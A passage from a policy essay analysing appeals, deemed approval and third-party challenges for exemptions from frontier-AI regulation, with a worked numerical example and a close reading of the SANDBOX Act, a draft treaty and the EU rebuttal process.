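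Schwartz also objected that Shavell's model lets losing parties choose whether to appeal but takes the cases before the first court as given. With exemptions, the prospect of an appeal affects who applies. A high-risk developer can expect to gain $5.2m by applying to the three-person board, or $9.7m if appeals are free. An appeal fee above $5m would remove this extra incentive to apply.

Fees work less well when developers misjudge their own models. A developer that wrongly believes its model is low-risk expects to win its appeal, so it will pay the fee. With the more accurate appeal body, society would still gain from appeals unless more than two-thirds of the refused high-risk developers made this mistake. The gain would disappear if 9% made it with the less accurate body.

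A developer may also know no more than the board. In that case, after a refusal, it would put the chance that its model is low-risk at 32%, and an appeal to the more accurate body would be worth $17.7m to it. Society would lose about $5.7m on average from each such appeal, so the fee should be high enough to discourage them. The best fee is about $21m. With that fee, a developer that judges its chances accurately will appeal only if it is at least 41% sure that its model is low-risk. Society also begins to gain from an appeal at 41%.

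A start-up with $20m could not pay this fee, however good its case. If the exemption would save it only $2m, the regulator could scale the fee down to between $0.2m and $1.8m. If the exemption is worth $50m to the start-up too, the regulator could instead take a deposit and refund it to developers that win their appeals. A deposit of $6m would deter a developer that knew its model was high-risk, while a low-risk developer would lose the deposit only one time in ten. But deterring developers that know no more than the board would require a deposit of about $27m, which is more than the start-up has. Charging only the winners would not work either, because a developer with a hopeless case would then risk nothing by appealing.

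A cheap preliminary review could help. Shavell (2010) considers letting appellants choose between a full appeal and a preliminary review, in which the court decides whether the case deserves a hearing. An appellant with a strong case would choose the full appeal, while one that was unsure could find out whether its case deserved a hearing before paying for one. A small AI developer might pay for one expert to read its file and then decide whether to risk the deposit.

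### What the regulator's silence should mean

A developer that never gets an answer is in much the same position as one that is refused. A legal deadline would help only if missing it had some consequence. Applicants prefer deemed approval, which means an application counts as approved if the agency doesn't decide in time.

Suppose the board runs out of time on one application in five. Society gains an average of $18.8m per applicant if the late applications are refused by default, but only $15.2m if they are approved, because exempting an unexamined applicant loses society $18m on average. Late cases are also unlikely to be typical, since difficult models take longer to assess. If half of the late applicants were high-risk, approval by default would reduce the average gain to $1.5m.

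Deemed approval, which grants an application automatically if the regulator misses its deadline, gives high-risk developers a reason to delay the decision by sending thousands of pages and answering questions slowly. A regulator can limit this by pausing the deadline until it receives complete answers, but it would do better to avoid deemed approval for dangerous models. When it misses a deadline, it could instead refund the application fee and send the case to the appeal body, which would review the model and make the first decision.

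### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), introduced in September 2025, would combine deemed approval with a free appeal. Companies could ask to have federal regulations waived or modified while they tested an AI product or offered it to customers. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points out that the programme could not waive state laws or laws that Congress itself passed, so it could not exempt a developer from California's SB 53. But the bill does cover regulations that Congress has ordered an agency to write, so if Congress told the Commerce Department to write safety rules for frontier models, developers could apply to have those rules waived.

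A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It would have to name the rules it wanted waived, describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them, and explain why the benefits outweighed the risks. The bill does not require applicants to submit test results. OSTP would have 14 days to forward the application to each agency responsible for any of those rules.

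The agency would then consult technical experts and the private sector and weigh the product's benefits, including jobs and business efficiency, against three kinds of risk. One is a "health and safety risk", which the bill defines as a risk "likely to cause" injury, death or serious damage to health. A product with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe is unlikely to cause one, so an agency that read the definition literally could leave out the danger that makes a frontier model high-risk.

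The agency has 90 days to decide and can request one 30-day extension. If the agency misses the deadline, OSTP must presume that it does not object and "may proceed". The bill doesn't specify how such a case ends. A waiver takes effect only after the company signs an agreement with OSTP and the head of the agency, so an agency that missed the deadline could perhaps still refuse to sign. But a company could sue if OSTP failed to provide an agreement after a waiver was granted.

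Refusing a waiver takes the agency the most work, because it has to explain what harm the waiver could cause, how likely the harm is, and why it could not approve part of the application or a revised version. The company can then appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the agency's concerns. Appealing is free. The director can also propose waivers and decide the appeal if an agency refuses one, which Kraus describes as OSTP ruling on "its own appeal".

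No one can know how accurate OSTP would be, but a lenient appeal body can undo nearly all of a careful board's work. Suppose OSTP granted 95% of appeals from low-risk developers and 90% of those from high-risk ones. If appeals were free, the average result in the invented example would fall from a gain of $23.5m to a loss of $13.7m, which is not much better than exempting everyone.

The rules after a grant also favour the company. A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for ten years in total. OSTP must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has breached its agreement and not fixed the breach. The company doesn't have to provide new evidence of safety.

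OSTP can revoke a waiver only if the company breaks the agreement, and must first give it at least 30 days to correct the problem. If a model turned out to be much more dangerous than anyone had thought, but its developer had complied with the agreement, OSTP would have no stated power to revoke the waiver before it expired. An agency could address this by writing into the agreement that the company must stop using the waiver if certain tests show a danger. Refusing to stop would then be a breach, though the company would still have at least 30 days to comply.

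The bill would require companies to report within 72 hours any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, but this one runs from the incident, so companies may be unable to meet it. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents at least four days after the attack, so even an honest company in its position would have missed the deadline. Like SB 53, the bill would not require companies to report the theft of a model if the stolen model had not yet harmed anyone.

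Each year, OSTP would recommend rules for Congress to amend or repeal, and Congress could act on the recommendations by simple majority. The purpose is to learn from waivers that worked safely. But OSTP would also have to list the rules that agencies refused to waive and explain why Congress should amend or repeal them. An agency that refused a waiver because the rule was protecting people could therefore see that rule recommended for repeal.

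### Supporters, critics and the state of the bill

Cruz argues that entrepreneurs need "room to breathe" within limits that keep the public safe, according to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox*. Industry groups such as the Information Technology Industry Council welcomed the bill. The best argument for it is that many federal rules are older than the technology they now govern. Kraus cites transport rules that assume a human driver, and notes that people lose out when regulation delays something useful. An agency with little interest in AI might also ignore applications for years unless the law required it to answer.

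The American Prospect reports the objection that the bill requires those who want to keep a rule to make the case for it, when normally a rule stays in force until somebody makes the case against it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, attacks the automatic waivers and OSTP's power to override agencies. The Writers Guild of America (2025) considers ten years far longer than any pilot project could need. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform warns in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that a White House office could give individual businesses exemptions as political favours.

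The National Taxpayers Union (2025) is a more surprising critic because it supports regulatory sandboxes. In *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, it objects that the bill treats the sandbox mainly as a way to create jobs, gives OSTP too much authority and allows long waivers without a clear reason. It argues that the sandbox should instead help regulators learn which rules need changing. This criticism is the most useful for repairing the bill, because a waiver meant to teach regulators something would have to specify what they hoped to learn and could end once they had learned it.

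Congress has not passed the bill. *SANDBOX Act* (2025), from the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, showed no action by mid-2026 beyond the bill's referral to a committee that Cruz chairs. AI sandbox provisions also appeared in another bill, and in August 2026 a coalition of civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove them, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still campaigning against the SANDBOX Act in late September, when it published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

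### Silence in a draft treaty and in Brussels

Deemed approval also appears in a proposal from people far more worried about AI than Cruz is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The draft treaty published with it would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Under *Article IV*, governments would have to report planned runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run would count as approved.

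The risk from this default is limited because the agency can extend the 30 days as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. Silence means consent only if the agency fails to send even that notice. The agency can also monitor the run and pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. Silence never permits a run above the ban threshold. The treaty's executive council would have to authorise an exception for any such run by a two-thirds vote.

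Unlimited extensions could let the agency block a harmless run forever without justifying a refusal. The treaty therefore lets governments appeal to the agency's director or executive council against excessive delays. Companies cannot appeal themselves, so a developer would have to persuade its government to do so.

In the EU, a provider's duties stay in force until the Commission answers its rebuttal. The provider can formally demand a decision and, if the Commission takes no position within two months, sue it for failing to act. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the provider has no right to reassessment under Article 52, but it has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

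EU judges can check whether the Commission followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors, but they are normally reluctant to replace its technical judgement with their own. If the provider wins, the Commission usually has to decide again, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime unless a judge suspends them. Cases often take more than a year, by which time the provider may have retired the model. Court review may therefore do more to make the Commission careful than to help a particular applicant.

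| | SANDBOX Act | Draft treaty | EU rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, plus 30 on request | 30 days, with unlimited extensions | None for the Commission |
| Effect of silence | OSTP presumes no objection | Approval, for runs up to 10^24 FLOP | Duties remain in force |
| Who can complain | Refused company, to OSTP | Government, about delays | Provider, to the EU courts |
| How an approval can end early | Uncorrected breach of the agreement | Pause for worrying abilities | Changed facts or misleading information |

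### Wrongful grants have no natural challenger

Appeals by refused applicants correct only wrongful refusals. A low-risk developer that is refused has every reason to appeal, but a high-risk developer that is wrongly exempted will keep quiet because it got the decision it wanted. In the example, the board's wrongful grants cost society $520m per 100 applicants, compared with $333m for its wrongful refusals, even though it makes four times as many wrongful refusals.

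Shavell's argument fails here because the developer, who has the useful information, benefits from a wrongful grant. The people whom the model might harm lose from it, but they may not know that the exemption exists, let alone that the developer left out a test. A right to appeal would do them little good unless somebody also gave them evidence.

One-sided appeals can also affect decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal leads judges to make better decisions and uses few resources, because judges who expect an appeal try to avoid giving cause for one. If only refusals can be appealed, though, an official can avoid being overruled by granting everything. This might offset the fear of blame that makes some officials refuse too often. Under the SANDBOX Act, however, refusing already takes more work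 than approving, and doing nothing takes the least work.

The bill lists some decisions that people can challenge in court, including an agency's written decision and OSTP's renewal of a waiver, so an opponent of a waiver could try to challenge a written grant. The list does not mention waivers granted by an agency's silence, which involve no written decision. A court might still review one under general administrative law if the opponent could show that the waiver had harmed them.

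Several bills discussed in Washington in 2026 would also give developers ways to challenge the government. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer ordered to suspend a model could request a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want companies to be able to challenge a decision to block a model. Anthropic's draft bill would let only a federal judge order a suspension, at the Commerce Department's request, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. These protections are reasonable, since a mistaken order could cost a company a lot of money. But the published descriptions mention no matching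 right for anyone who thinks the government was wrong not to act against a model.

### Who could challenge a grant

One remedy is to let third parties sue. This has worked in fuel regulation, where biofuel groups challenged three small-refinery exemptions and an American appeals court threw them out in 2020, though the Supreme Court overturned part of that ruling the following year. The biofuel groups could sue because the exemptions cost their members sales. American federal courts require that kind of concrete injury, and a small increase in everyone's risk of an epidemic probably would not qualify. In the EU courts, someone who did not receive the decision normally has to show that it concerns them directly and individually. The Commission also does not have to publish its decisions on rebuttals, so they may never learn there is anything to challenge.

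Legislators could widen these rights. European environmental law lets qualifying environmental groups ask an EU institution to review some of its own decisions, and go to court if they disagree with the answer. An AI law could give research institutes and public-interest groups a similar right. To use it, they would need to see the application, perhaps under the confidential arrangements that the Commission already uses for outside experts.

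Rival developers would be better informed challengers, because they understand the tests and may have found the same danger in their own models. But they also profit from delay, so if a challenge automatically suspended the exemption for six months, a rival could gain by bringing one it expected to lose. The exemption should therefore stay in force during a challenge unless the challenger's evidence is enough on its own to justify suspending it. Requiring a deposit would discourage rivals from bringing weak challenges, but an institute with no money at stake should pay little or nothing.

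Another remedy is to have a second panel review every grant. Suppose this panel is right 90% of the time, whichever kind of model it sees. In the original example, it would cancel most of the wrongful grants but also about seven correct ones per 100 applicants. Society would gain about $2.5m per review, so a review would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

The legislature could also pay a public advocate to look for bad grants and appeal against them. Many American states have a similar office that represents customers when a power company wants to raise its prices. Unlike a team that writes a risk case before the decision, the advocate would be able to take the board's decision to a higher body. Suppose it challenges 60% of wrongful grants and 5% of correct ones, and the appeal body is again right 90% of the time. Here is how the two remedies compare, before costs, if the original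 board decides by majority:

| Remedy | Hearings per 100 applicants | Gain per applicant, original example | Gain per applicant if a high-risk model threatens $2,500m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every grant | 74 | $1.8m | $43.0m |
| Public advocate | 5 | $2.7m | $27.4m |

In the original example, using an advocate works better than reviewing every grant and requires far fewer hearings, because the advocate doesn't challenge most correct grants. At the higher stakes, reviewing every grant works better, because the advocate misses four in ten wrongful grants and each one does so much harm. A regulator could reasonably use an advocate for ordinary exemptions and review every grant that might contribute to a catastrophe.

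Both sets of figures depend on the second review being independent of the first, so the advocate needs the power to demand documents and have the model tested again, not just a copy of the application. It also needs a budget that the regulator cannot cut after losing a case. Fees from refused applicants could pay for part of that budget.

None of these remedies can help if the damage is done before anyone challenges the grant. For exemptions that cannot be reversed, such as permission to publish a model's weights, the regulator should announce its decision and reasons at least 30 days before the exemption begins. This waiting period also delays low-risk developers, so a regulator would want to use it only for irreversible exemptions.
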